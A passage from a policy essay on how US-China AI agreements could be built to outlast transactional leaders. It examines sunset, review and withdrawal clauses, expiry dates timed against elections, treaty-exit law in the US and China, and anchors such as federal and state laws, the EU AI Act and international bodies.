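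An exchange like this gives a transactional leader very little to trade. He can't threaten to drop a safeguard that his own officials want or accuse the other side of breaking a promise it never made. The Brookings proposal would also exclude export controls, access to American models and Chinese limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It even rules out shared norms as a goal.

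The record since 2023 gives this view some support. The network of institutes, the nearest existing example of what MacCarthy and Schonander want, lasted, and so did the Biden-Xi nuclear statement, which they hold up as a model. But the Geneva talks were also a modest exchange, and they ended after one meeting. Leaders can cancel talks as easily as deals. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It helped the network that its members were mostly friendly countries.

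If each government does only what it would have done anyway, the exchange can improve their methods and prevent misunderstandings, but it can't stop a race that both would prefer to avoid. The exchange would last partly because it requires so little of either government. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a middle option, a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think even Triolo's version is premature until the two sides trust each other more.

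The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, expected more from him. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support, allies, and maybe the Nobel Peace Prize*, Salvador (2026) urged the United States and China to reach "implementable agreements" by September on stopping the spread of dangerous AI and on standards for acceptable use. He acknowledged that China had not been a trusted competitor and that some terms could burden American companies. To address the lack of trust, he proposed checking compliance by technical means.

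Salvador also cited a poll in which 77 percent of respondents supported a deal to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, while 9 percent opposed it. With that much public support for a deal, a president who firmly controls his party could probably win over Republicans who would have attacked Biden for the same agreement. But the question was an easy one, because the pollsters didn't ask whether American companies should accept limits or inspections in return.

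By September, Trump had secured a channel and a promise of further talks. This fell well short of Salvador's target, but it was more than Biden got from Geneva, and it took only four months. Mythos is part of the reason, since Biden never negotiated while both governments were alarmed about a specific model. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a means of competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

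A strict rule against releasing dangerous models, meant to keep AI from terrorists, would mainly restrict China. Almost all of China's models are open, and Chinese companies rely on this to spread them at home and abroad, while the strongest American models are closed. Bessent complained to Axios that Chinese open models offer 80 or 90 percent of the power of American ones "without guardrails". In return for accepting the rule, Beijing would probably ask for something large, such as chips, which would make the larger deal a trade that a later president could reopen.

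Salvador suggested that more agreements with China would earn Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. For a leader who cares about his place in history, that could be a stronger incentive than anything in the text of an agreement. But he would receive the prize mostly for signing, and he would keep it even if the agreement collapsed a year later.

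## Sunset, review and withdrawal clauses

A leader who dislikes an agreement he inherited can break it, leave it or wait for it to end. His choice depends partly on its wording. A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. A review clause requires them to reconsider the agreement at set times but doesn't end it. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave, usually after a notice period.

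### Why governments choose agreements that expire

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has long argued that a permanent agreement is often no more serious a commitment than a temporary one. Governments sign based on what they know, but prices, technologies and rivals then change in ways none of them can control. A government that fears being stuck in a bad deal may refuse to sign a permanent one, so an end date works as insurance. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, predicted that governments would use end dates more when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk, and less when such clauses were burdensome. A random sample of agreements supported these predictions.

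In 1962, for example, coffee-exporting countries wanted quotas that would keep the price up. Brazil and Colombia hoped to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. One group or the other would have refused to sign a permanent division, but both could accept a temporary one because they would soon bargain again. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, notes that the parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and that Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over that time.

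The United States and China would face a similar problem with a limit on AI training. If China expects to catch up in chips, it has little reason to accept a permanent limit that reflects its position in 2027, but it might accept a five-year limit.

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) examines a sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series, covering 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged how uncertain each agreement's subject was, and another recorded the clauses. About 60 percent of the agreements dealt with highly uncertain subjects. Most had an end date, including over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. The book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* reports that 70 percent had a withdrawal clause and 19 percent had an escape clause, which lets a party suspend some obligations for a time. Only 13 agreements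 had none of these.

*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions, as well as uncertainty, shape how long governments commit themselves. Few such institutions exist for AI.

Koremenos judges durability by whether cooperation continues, even through a series of short agreements. That is reasonable for the coffee agreements, because the parties kept returning to negotiate. Limits on American and Russian long-range weapons also continued through a series of agreements, from START in 1991 to New START. That series ended in February 2026, when the two governments had no successor ready. An end date is safe only if the leaders in office on that date want another agreement.

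### How much warning a departing government gives

Withdrawal clauses can make governments more willing to join an agreement, because they know they can leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that long notice periods also reassure governments that their partners can't leave suddenly to exploit them. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports Koremenos's finding that treaties dealing with enforcement problems, where members are tempted to cheat, are more likely to have longer notice periods.

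Some treaties also bar withdrawal for an initial period. The Paris climate agreement barred it for three years and then required a year's notice. That added up to four years, the length of a presidential term, which is why Trump's first withdrawal took effect so late. The initial period was over by the time of his second withdrawal. This kind of clause therefore protects an agreement only from the next president.

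*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 agreements. Finke calculates that a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile of that group, so nearly three quarters of the agreements require at least that much. Nuclear treaties tend to require little notice. New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both set three months. The UN treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months and doesn't let a party leave while it is at war, but no nuclear power has joined it.

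### Finke's five-year limit

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. No member can remotely switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a country's reputation. What would have to happen before the members raised the cap?

Existing treaties offer little help in drafting a clause that ends an agreement once the parties reach a stated goal. Finke surveyed START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, and none has such a clause. Their exit rules mostly cover states that want to leave early.

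Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it
- sovereignty: whether governments keep enough freedom to change their minds
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell when the members have met the condition
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

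| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
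| Conditions that the parties set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. "Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, from cyberattacks to unemployment. It is the only condition with a high score for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could decide whether it has been met, though governments might reject the council's view of the risk. A period without incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

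Finke's answer is to start the cap at once and settle the conditions later. The ozone treaties are the model, with one change: the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone began with research and imposed no binding cuts. Finke proposes that:

- the agreement run for five years
- a new organisation use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the cap
- the parties be able to extend the agreement by two years, or end it, if they can't agree on the conditions
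- any party be able to leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events require it.

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. Members need to be free to respond before it is finished. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four. A member that gives four months' notice on the day construction starts would be free to respond just as a build that fast finishes. If the notice period were 12 months, the outsider would have an eight-month head start.

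But unless the agreement also restricted construction, a departing member could use the same four months to build its own data centre and start a giant training run on the day its withdrawal took effect. Its former partners would have four months to prepare, which is enough only if they have spare chips and can build as fast. Finke accepts that faster construction would change the calculation, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

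The extension rule looks more dangerous under a transactional leader. If the parties can't agree on conditions, the agreement survives only if they agree to extend it, so one leader could end it by refusing, or ask for almost anything in return for two more years. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide instead, but that wouldn't help much if the group included both the United States and China.

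### A draft agreement that is hard to leave

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement with no end date. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that fears superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The draft agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. A conference would review the agreement every three years, instead of every five as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because AI changes quickly. If the conference failed to agree on anything, the agreement would continue.

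The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let a party withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition taken from arms control. Before leaving, the party would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

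A leader who followed these terms would give up the chips he needed to race, which removes the main reason for an opportunistic exit. But a president who has decided to race is unlikely to spend a year handing them over first. He would probably refuse, or give no notice and cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, and say that their terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

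Tough exit terms may also keep governments from signing. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives up future bargaining power when it accepts clauses that make leaving difficult. Beijing may expect to grow stronger in AI as it develops its own chips, and Washington may expect the same because its companies lead. If so, both will resist such clauses. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes a similar dilemma in nuclear arms control, where negotiators want their results to last but often need a withdrawal clause to get the treaty through a legislature.

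Easy exits also discourage deep cooperation. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), governments that know a partner might leave cooperate less deeply from the start, but they never find it best to cooperate so little that the risk of exit disappears. By that logic, any AI agreement that limits something important will carry some risk of being lost.

The draft's amendment procedure is also a weakness. An Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, and it does protect against one impatient leader. But two transactional leaders who both wanted higher limits could raise them at a summit without any other member's consent.

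### What Trump did with a review clause

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) is a recent test of a review clause. Trump negotiated this trade deal in his first term. It took effect on 1 July 2020 and was set to last 16 years. After six years, the three governments had to say whether they wanted to extend it for another 16. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* reports that Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative at the time, argued that regular reviews gave Congress more oversight than an "eternal" trade agreement would.

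On 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement (USMCA), but the United States said it "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The three governments must now hold a review every year until they all agree to extend the deal or it expires on 1 July 2036. They can also extend it between reviews if all three leaders confirm in writing.

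A week before the review, Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, told reporters, "Your worst-case scenario is that it continues for 10 years." He added that nobody had given the six months' notice needed to withdraw, according to Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026). He has been right so far, and the deal's lower tariffs and customs rules still apply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026). If the deal had contained a six-year sunset clause instead, the American refusal would have ended it that day.

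But the review clause also gave Trump a way to reopen a deal he had made, without breaking or leaving it. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he would keep negotiating over the agreement and American trade deficits. On 18 November, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Trump for just under 20 minutes in Shenzhen. Carney described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). Trump will have two more annual reviews in office, in 2027 and 2028, and his successors could have seven.

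The agreement remains in force but has lost some of its value. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that by November the United States was charging tariffs of 50 percent on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Canada has meanwhile moved closer to Beijing on trade, and Carney and Xi agreed that same week to ease restrictions on Canadian pork. The tariffs may have driven this shift more than the missing extension did. Still, a government that became equally unsure about the future of an AI agreement might protect itself by quietly preparing to train larger models.

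The case is only a partial guide to AI agreements. Another president might also have wanted changes to the trade deal, and Canada and Mexico depend on the American market far more than China does. China could respond to an American refusal by refusing as well. Still, the review clause left ten years between one leader's refusal and the end of the agreement, which a sunset clause could not have done.

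### Expiry dates and election dates

New START came up for expiry 16 days after Biden's inauguration only because its ten-year term happened to end then. Negotiators of an AI agreement could choose the expiry date deliberately.

The next American presidential elections are on 7 November 2028 and 2 November 2032, with inaugurations on the following 20 January. Four possible expiry dates would leave the decision to presidents in very different positions:

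| Expiry date | Who decides | Time left in the term | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Trump, five weeks before the election | Under 4 months | The agreement becomes a campaign issue |
| 15 December 2028 | Trump, after the election | 5 weeks | He has little to lose by letting it end |
| 5 February 2029 | A president 16 days into the job | Almost 4 years | There is no time to negotiate |
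| 1 February 2031 | The same president, two years later | Almost 2 years | A hostile president has had two years to prepare |

If an agreement expires just before an election, the decision to renew it falls to a president who may soon be gone, and China might prefer to wait for the winner. The outgoing president could still extend the agreement, but his successor might treat the extension as a trick to constrain him.

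An expiry just after an inauguration at least gives the decision to a president who will live with it for four years. Biden extended New START in time because he already wanted the extension and the text needed no changes. An undecided new president, with many senior posts still empty, could easily miss the deadline. A government seeking concessions could also exploit the short deadline.

The midpoint of a term is the best of the four dates for renewal. By then the president has a staff and has seen how the agreement works, and he would still suffer if it collapsed during his remaining two years. But a president determined to end the agreement would refuse to renew it on any date.

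The length of each term determines whether later expiry dates are also well timed. An agreement that took effect on 1 February 2027 and ran for five-year terms would first expire nine months before the 2032 election. If the parties renewed it, it would next expire on 1 February 2037, 12 days after an inauguration, almost exactly the position New START was in. Four-year terms from the same date would expire in 2031, 2035 and 2039, always about two years after an inauguration.

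In China, the Communist Party normally chooses its leadership at a congress every five years. Congresses are due in 2027 and 2032, so if Finke's five-year agreement began in early 2027, it would expire in 2032, when both countries would be choosing leaders. Xi could also die or be suddenly removed between congresses. The parties could prepare for that with a clause requiring them to meet within, say, 90 days of any change of leader, without putting the agreement up for renewal.

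### What a leader does as the end date approaches

A sunset clause can prevent a breach. A leader who dislikes an agreement with a year left may wait for it to end, since that spares him accusations of cheating and keeps inspectors in place until the last day. His successor could then propose a new agreement without first settling whether the old one was still legally binding. If the Iran nuclear deal had been about to expire in 2018, Trump might have let it lapse instead of withdrawing.

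But an end date also weakens the reason to comply, because a leader who expects no renewal has little future cooperation to lose. The earlier repeated game can show how much this matters. If the agreement comes up for renewal every period, and r is the chance that the parties renew it, a leader complies when

δpr ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5 for cheating, R = 3 for mutual compliance and P = 1 after the agreement ends, the right-hand side is 0.50. A leader whose δp (his patience times his chance of staying in office) is 0.86 would keep a permanent agreement, but would keep a renewable one only if he thinks the chance of renewal is at least 58 percent. If the agreement has a longer term, the incentive to cheat is strongest near the end, but it can spread back to earlier years, as it does when everybody knows when a president will leave office.

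Finke warns that companies expecting the limits to end would prepare for it and lobby governments as the date approached. If the agreement capped only training, they could legally prepare for a race by buying chips, collecting training data and building data centres. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit chip production, partly to prevent such stockpiling.

Annual renewal would also give each American president about four chances per term to demand concessions, while renewal every five years would give at most one, and none in one term out of five. With fewer renewal dates, though, the parties may have to live longer with a limit that no longer makes sense.

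### What happens if nobody acts

Negotiators can reduce some of these problems with automatic renewal, under which an agreement starts a new term unless one party objects by a set date. With such a clause, New START would have continued in February 2021 even if Biden had needed another month. It might also have continued in 2026, since Trump seemed too indifferent to end it himself, though he might have objected if that had been the only way to stop it. Automatic renewal mostly protects an agreement from distracted and indifferent leaders, because a hostile leader can object and a transactional one can threaten to.

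An agreement with no end date and a notice period works similarly. *Contracting on Time* (2005) compares such "evergreen" contracts with fixed-term contracts that the parties keep renegotiating, and finds that either can give two trading partners the right incentive to invest. The model assumes contracts that a court could enforce, so it applies only loosely to rival governments. But evergreen agreements have an advantage for AI. A five-year agreement guarantees 60 months of limits on its first day and almost none on its last, whereas an evergreen agreement with 12 months' notice always guarantees 12, as long as the parties obey it.

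Renewal by default goes further, because one party's objection can't stop it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but the conference at the end of that term could only choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. In 1995, the conference extended it indefinitely. Under the same rule, a leader couldn't end an AI agreement by refusing to renew it. He could still use the withdrawal clause, but he would have to give notice and publicly take responsibility for leaving.

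Staggered expiry gives different parts of an agreement different end dates. An incident hotline could be permanent even if the training cap lasted only four years. Inspections should outlast the cap, so that each side can see whether the other is starting to race. Under the Iran deal, monitoring was due to continue for years after the limits on centrifuges ended. By contrast, inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty stopped 18 years before the treaty did. But every extra date is another chance to bargain, and a leader could renew the parts he liked and let the others lapse.

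Some obligations could continue after a party leaves. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. Investment lawyers confusingly call these provisions sunset clauses too. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, studied 473 such treaties and argues that a long period of protection can help the host governments it was meant to restrain, once their reputations have improved. An AI agreement might similarly require two more years of inspections after a withdrawal. An investor can take a government to a tribunal for ignoring such a clause, but inspectors can't get into a data centre if the departing government has locked them out.

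## Anchoring an agreement in law and institutions

Exit terms restrain only a leader who chooses to follow them. Tying the agreement to laws, agencies, courts, international bodies or firms adds obstacles outside the agreement, because a leader would have to change these before he could drop it.

### Binding the next government

Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, asked when governments use alliances to bind their successors. A defence pact commits future leaders to close military cooperation, while a consultation pact leaves them more discretion. She predicted that a government would be more likely to choose a defence pact if:

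- its potential successors had different views of the alliance
- it expected to lose power soon
- the costs of binding itself were not too high.

Data on alliances between 1945 and 2003 supported these predictions. This is evidence that governments try to bind their successors, not that they succeed.

Biden met the first two conditions in November 2024. His party had just lost the presidency to one that disliked his AI policy, yet his agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons was only a political commitment. The third condition may explain why, since he had two months left in office and no realistic prospect of a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Xi has little reason to bind a successor, since he doesn't expect to leave office in his lifetime.

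A transactional leader like Trump would be especially reluctant to bind the United States, but a Democrat could well replace him in January 2029. Congress could reduce that reluctance by passing a restriction on leaving the agreement that takes effect on 20 January 2029. Trump would then protect his agreement from the next president without giving up anything himself.

### Who can take the United States out

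The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how presidents came to end treaties without Congress. Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law in 1798, and for most of the 19th century presidents and Congress shared the decision. In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a trade treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress, and over the next century it became normal for presidents to act alone in this way.

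Senate approval is a weak barrier to leaving an agreement. Trump's first administration left at least 12 major agreements, five of which the Senate had approved, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). The Senate approved the UN climate convention without opposition in 1992. Trump gave notice to leave it on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect one year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). Leaving the Paris Agreement, which the Senate never voted on, also required one signature and a one-year wait.

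In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, and attributed this to the political effort of winning the Senate's consent. Koremenos replied that an agreement's duration doesn't show how serious the commitment is. Presidents may also send the Senate the agreements that already have broad support, and those would probably last longer whichever form they took.

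Senate approval may do more to help the United States rejoin an agreement than to prevent it from leaving. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* argues that the Senate's 1992 consent remains valid, so a future president could rejoin the climate convention without another vote. The United States would become a member again after 90 days. No court has ruled on this theory.

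The courts have also not settled whether a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him. A trial judge ruled for them, and an appeals court ruled for Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding the question. Four justices considered it a political matter for the president and Congress to resolve. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress had taken no formal action against the withdrawal.

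Congress took such action for one treaty, the North Atlantic Treaty, in 2023. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* forbids the president to suspend or end American membership without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars him from spending public money on an exit. According to Lawfare, the law's supporters wanted to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue.

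No president has tested the NATO law. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the president alone decides whether to leave a treaty and that Congress can't restrict him. The opinion defended Trump's exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Trump had ignored Congress's requirement of 120 days' notice before any exit, and Congress took no formal action. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary* also warns that the NATO law may be unconstitutional. But the Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges can decide whether a law on foreign affairs is constitutional, so a court might be less willing to dismiss a NATO case than it was in 1979.

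Someone would still need the right to sue, which requires a concrete personal injury. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a July meeting at which lawyers and congressional staff searched for possible plaintiffs. They suggested Americans who work directly for NATO (perhaps fewer than 100 people), defence contractors, and Virginia, where a university appears to have a NATO contract. The contractors have the clearest financial injury but little desire to sue the administration.

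Negotiators of an AI agreement could deliberately create such plaintiffs. If an international body paid American universities to test models, those universities would lose money when the president withdrew from the agreement, and would have grounds to sue. Congress could also authorise a lawsuit in its own name. An early version of the NATO law did so, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision to save the rest of the bill.

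On 24 September 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the NATO Shield Act, a stronger restriction that would cancel any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026). Under a similar rule for an AI agreement, a withdrawal would lapse if Congress did not act.

### An illegal exit can still count abroad

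Even a US court ruling against a president's withdrawal could come too late to save the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can sometimes escape a treaty if its leader obviously violated a fundamental domestic law by joining. Swaine's *International Foreign Relations Law* explains that the convention has no equivalent rule for leaving. If a president sent China a notice of withdrawal that US law forbade, China could treat it as valid once the notice period ended.

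Most participants at the Brookings meeting therefore thought NATO's one-year notice period was probably the only practical window for a lawsuit. Finke's proposed AI agreement would give the courts just four months, which would make any domestic restriction on leaving much harder to enforce in time. Swaine suggests requiring a departing government to state its legal authority for leaving. Negotiators could go further and make a notice invalid unless it came with proof of whatever approval that country's law requires.

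Verdier and Versteeg's *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* found a sustained trend elsewhere towards parliamentary involvement in making treaties, using data on 101 countries between 1815 and 2013. Swaine notes that it also found a growing number of countries that require parliament's approval to leave a treaty, including Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Chile. But the study didn't assess whether governments obey those rules.

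Two court cases suggest how much such rules can delay an exit. In January 2017, the British Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval before starting to leave the European Union, and Parliament gave it within two months. In February 2017, a South African court ruled that the government had acted illegally by giving notice to leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. The government revoked the notice before it took effect, and the country remained a member. Requiring a vote can stop a hasty exit, but it does little when the leader's party also wants to leave.

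### What Xi's successor would inherit

On paper, China's president has less power to leave a treaty than the American president does. China's 1990 law on concluding treaties gives the decision to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that legislates between the congress's annual sessions. The president then carries out the committee's decision. Under Article 19, the procedure for leaving a treaty follows the procedure for joining it.

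In practice, the Communist Party decides. The Standing Committee's rules (National People's Congress, amended 2022) require it to uphold the party's leadership. Since January 2023, officials must also report treaties that involve vital national interests to the party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Withdrawing from such a treaty would presumably follow the same route. When Xi wanted to abolish presidential term limits in 2018, the full congress approved the change by 2,958 votes to 2. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, so a leader who controlled the party could probably leave an AI treaty within weeks, not counting any notice period.

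The legal form could still affect how easily officials below the top leader can end an agreement. Chinese government departments can conclude agreements on matters within their own powers, and under Article 19 they could presumably end them the same way. An AI incident channel based on a memorandum between two departments might so depend on one minister. Under Chinese law, an agreement must go to the Standing Committee if it is a political treaty, if it conflicts with Chinese law, or if the parties agree that it needs ratification. Washington could ask for a ratification clause, which would leave the decision to end the agreement to the national leadership.

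If Xi's successor dominated the party, he could end the agreement. If he were still competing for power, he would have to consider his rivals, who might accuse him of provoking a crisis with Washington if he ended the agreement or of giving in to Washington if he kept it. Xi's support might not protect the agreement for long after he left power. In early 1977 Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, backed a slogan promising to uphold whatever Mao had decided. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping's allies had pushed the party to abandon it.

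### Six possible anchors

Governments could tie an AI agreement to several kinds of institution. The times in this table are rough estimates based on normal procedures and past cases.

| Anchor | Formal way to undo it | Likely time | Quicker way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Congress repeals it | A year or more, if ever | The president stops enforcing it |
| US state law | Congress overrides it, or a court strikes it down | Months to years | The president threatens the state's federal funding |
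| EU AI Act | European governments and lawmakers amend it | One to three years | Washington threatens tariffs |
| Technical agency | An official order, or a new law if Congress created it | Days, or a year or more | The government cuts its staff or changes its mission |
| International body | The government gives notice and leaves | Usually three to twelve months | The government stops paying and attending |
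| Duties on firms | Lawmakers repeal them, or the parties end the contracts | Months to years | Regulators stop checking |

**Federal laws.** Three major proposals were before Congress by 4 December 2026, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

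- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

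The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to an international limit on training. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would start only a few months before Trump left office.

These proposals contain no promises to China, but similar laws could protect an agreement with it. The Congressional Research Service notes that leaving NATO would not automatically repeal the American laws that refer to it. If Congress wrote a training limit into ordinary law, a president who left the agreement would still need Congress to lift the limit. But American companies would object strongly to the limit once China was no longer bound.

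A president can't repeal a state law. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those reports could supply an international incident channel with information even if federal officials lost interest. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but attempts in Congress to override them have had less success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. A president might still win in court by arguing that a state was interfering with diplomacy. The Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance for that reason in 2003.

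Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers. The Next Web reported that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and neither Trump nor Xi can change it. It took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force, so repealing it would probably be slow too.

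But European officials can weaken the AI Act themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the act's other rules after complaints from industry and Washington. Some lawyers also argue that the act's research exemption covers models that companies are still testing. If they are right, a company could train a dangerous model in secret and stay outside the act by keeping the model in-house.

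The Commerce Department created the American centre that tests advanced models by its own decision, which is why it could rename the centre so easily. If Congress established the centre in law and gave it the job of answering the AI incident channel, closing the centre would take another law. Its Chinese counterpart would have no such protection from the party's leaders, but officials who had exchanged test methods for years would at least know whom to call.

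An international body with its own staff could keep inspecting and reporting while governments changed. Its funding would matter as much as its legal status. A hostile leader could stop annual payments after one budget, but if members paid five years' costs into a fund at the start, the body could outlast an American presidential term. It would still need permission to enter a country's data centres.

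An agreement could require each government to make AI companies keep records of large training runs, accept outside tests and report incidents. Contracts with insurers, cloud providers and foreign customers could repeat those requirements. A president who tells regulators to stop checking still can't easily stop a customer from suing over a broken contract. Such contracts would help less in China, where a company is unlikely to win a lawsuit that the party opposes.

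### How leaders get around institutions

Gunitsky's warning that personalist leaders hollow out institutions applies to any law or institution within their own government that anchors an agreement. Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He kept extending the order for a year while he negotiated a sale and discussed it with Xi. A limit on AI training could become a bargaining chip in the same way. Only the attorney general could take the company to court for violating the TikTok law. Congress could avoid this weakness by letting states and injured people sue AI developers, as the SAFE AI Act would partly do.

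A legal basis did not save the US Agency for International Development. Congress had established the foreign aid agency in law and had not voted to abolish it, but Trump's administration froze its spending in January 2025, dismissed most of its staff and ended its operations by July.

In other cases, a government stops participating without formally leaving. Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from UN entities as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities" as far as the law permits. In 2025, while still a full member of the climate convention, the United States failed to submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions, according to Just Security. According to Brookings, European governments worry less about a formal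 American exit from NATO than about Washington leaving posts empty and blocking decisions. An injunction would do little to prevent this, because the North Atlantic Treaty requires few specific actions.

The dispute over US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) shows the limits of a legal condition on leaving. The WHO maintains that the United States has not validly withdrawn because American law requires it to pay its outstanding dues first. That argument may help a future president return, but it hasn't restored American funding. After losing its largest donor, the WHO planned to cut almost a quarter of its staff.

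Leaders can also take control of an institution and keep its legal powers for themselves. Russia's 2020 constitutional amendments let the Constitutional Court block decisions by international bodies and let the president start proceedings to remove the court's judges. If an AI agreement relied on Russian courts, Putin could use them to justify breaking it.

Less personalist leaders also do some of this. The United States began blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court under Obama. Trump continued, and by December 2019 the court had too few judges to hear cases. Biden didn't reverse the policy. The European Union, China and other members responded by creating a substitute court for disputes among themselves, which preserved part of the system without the United States.

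### Why separate anchors are harder to remove

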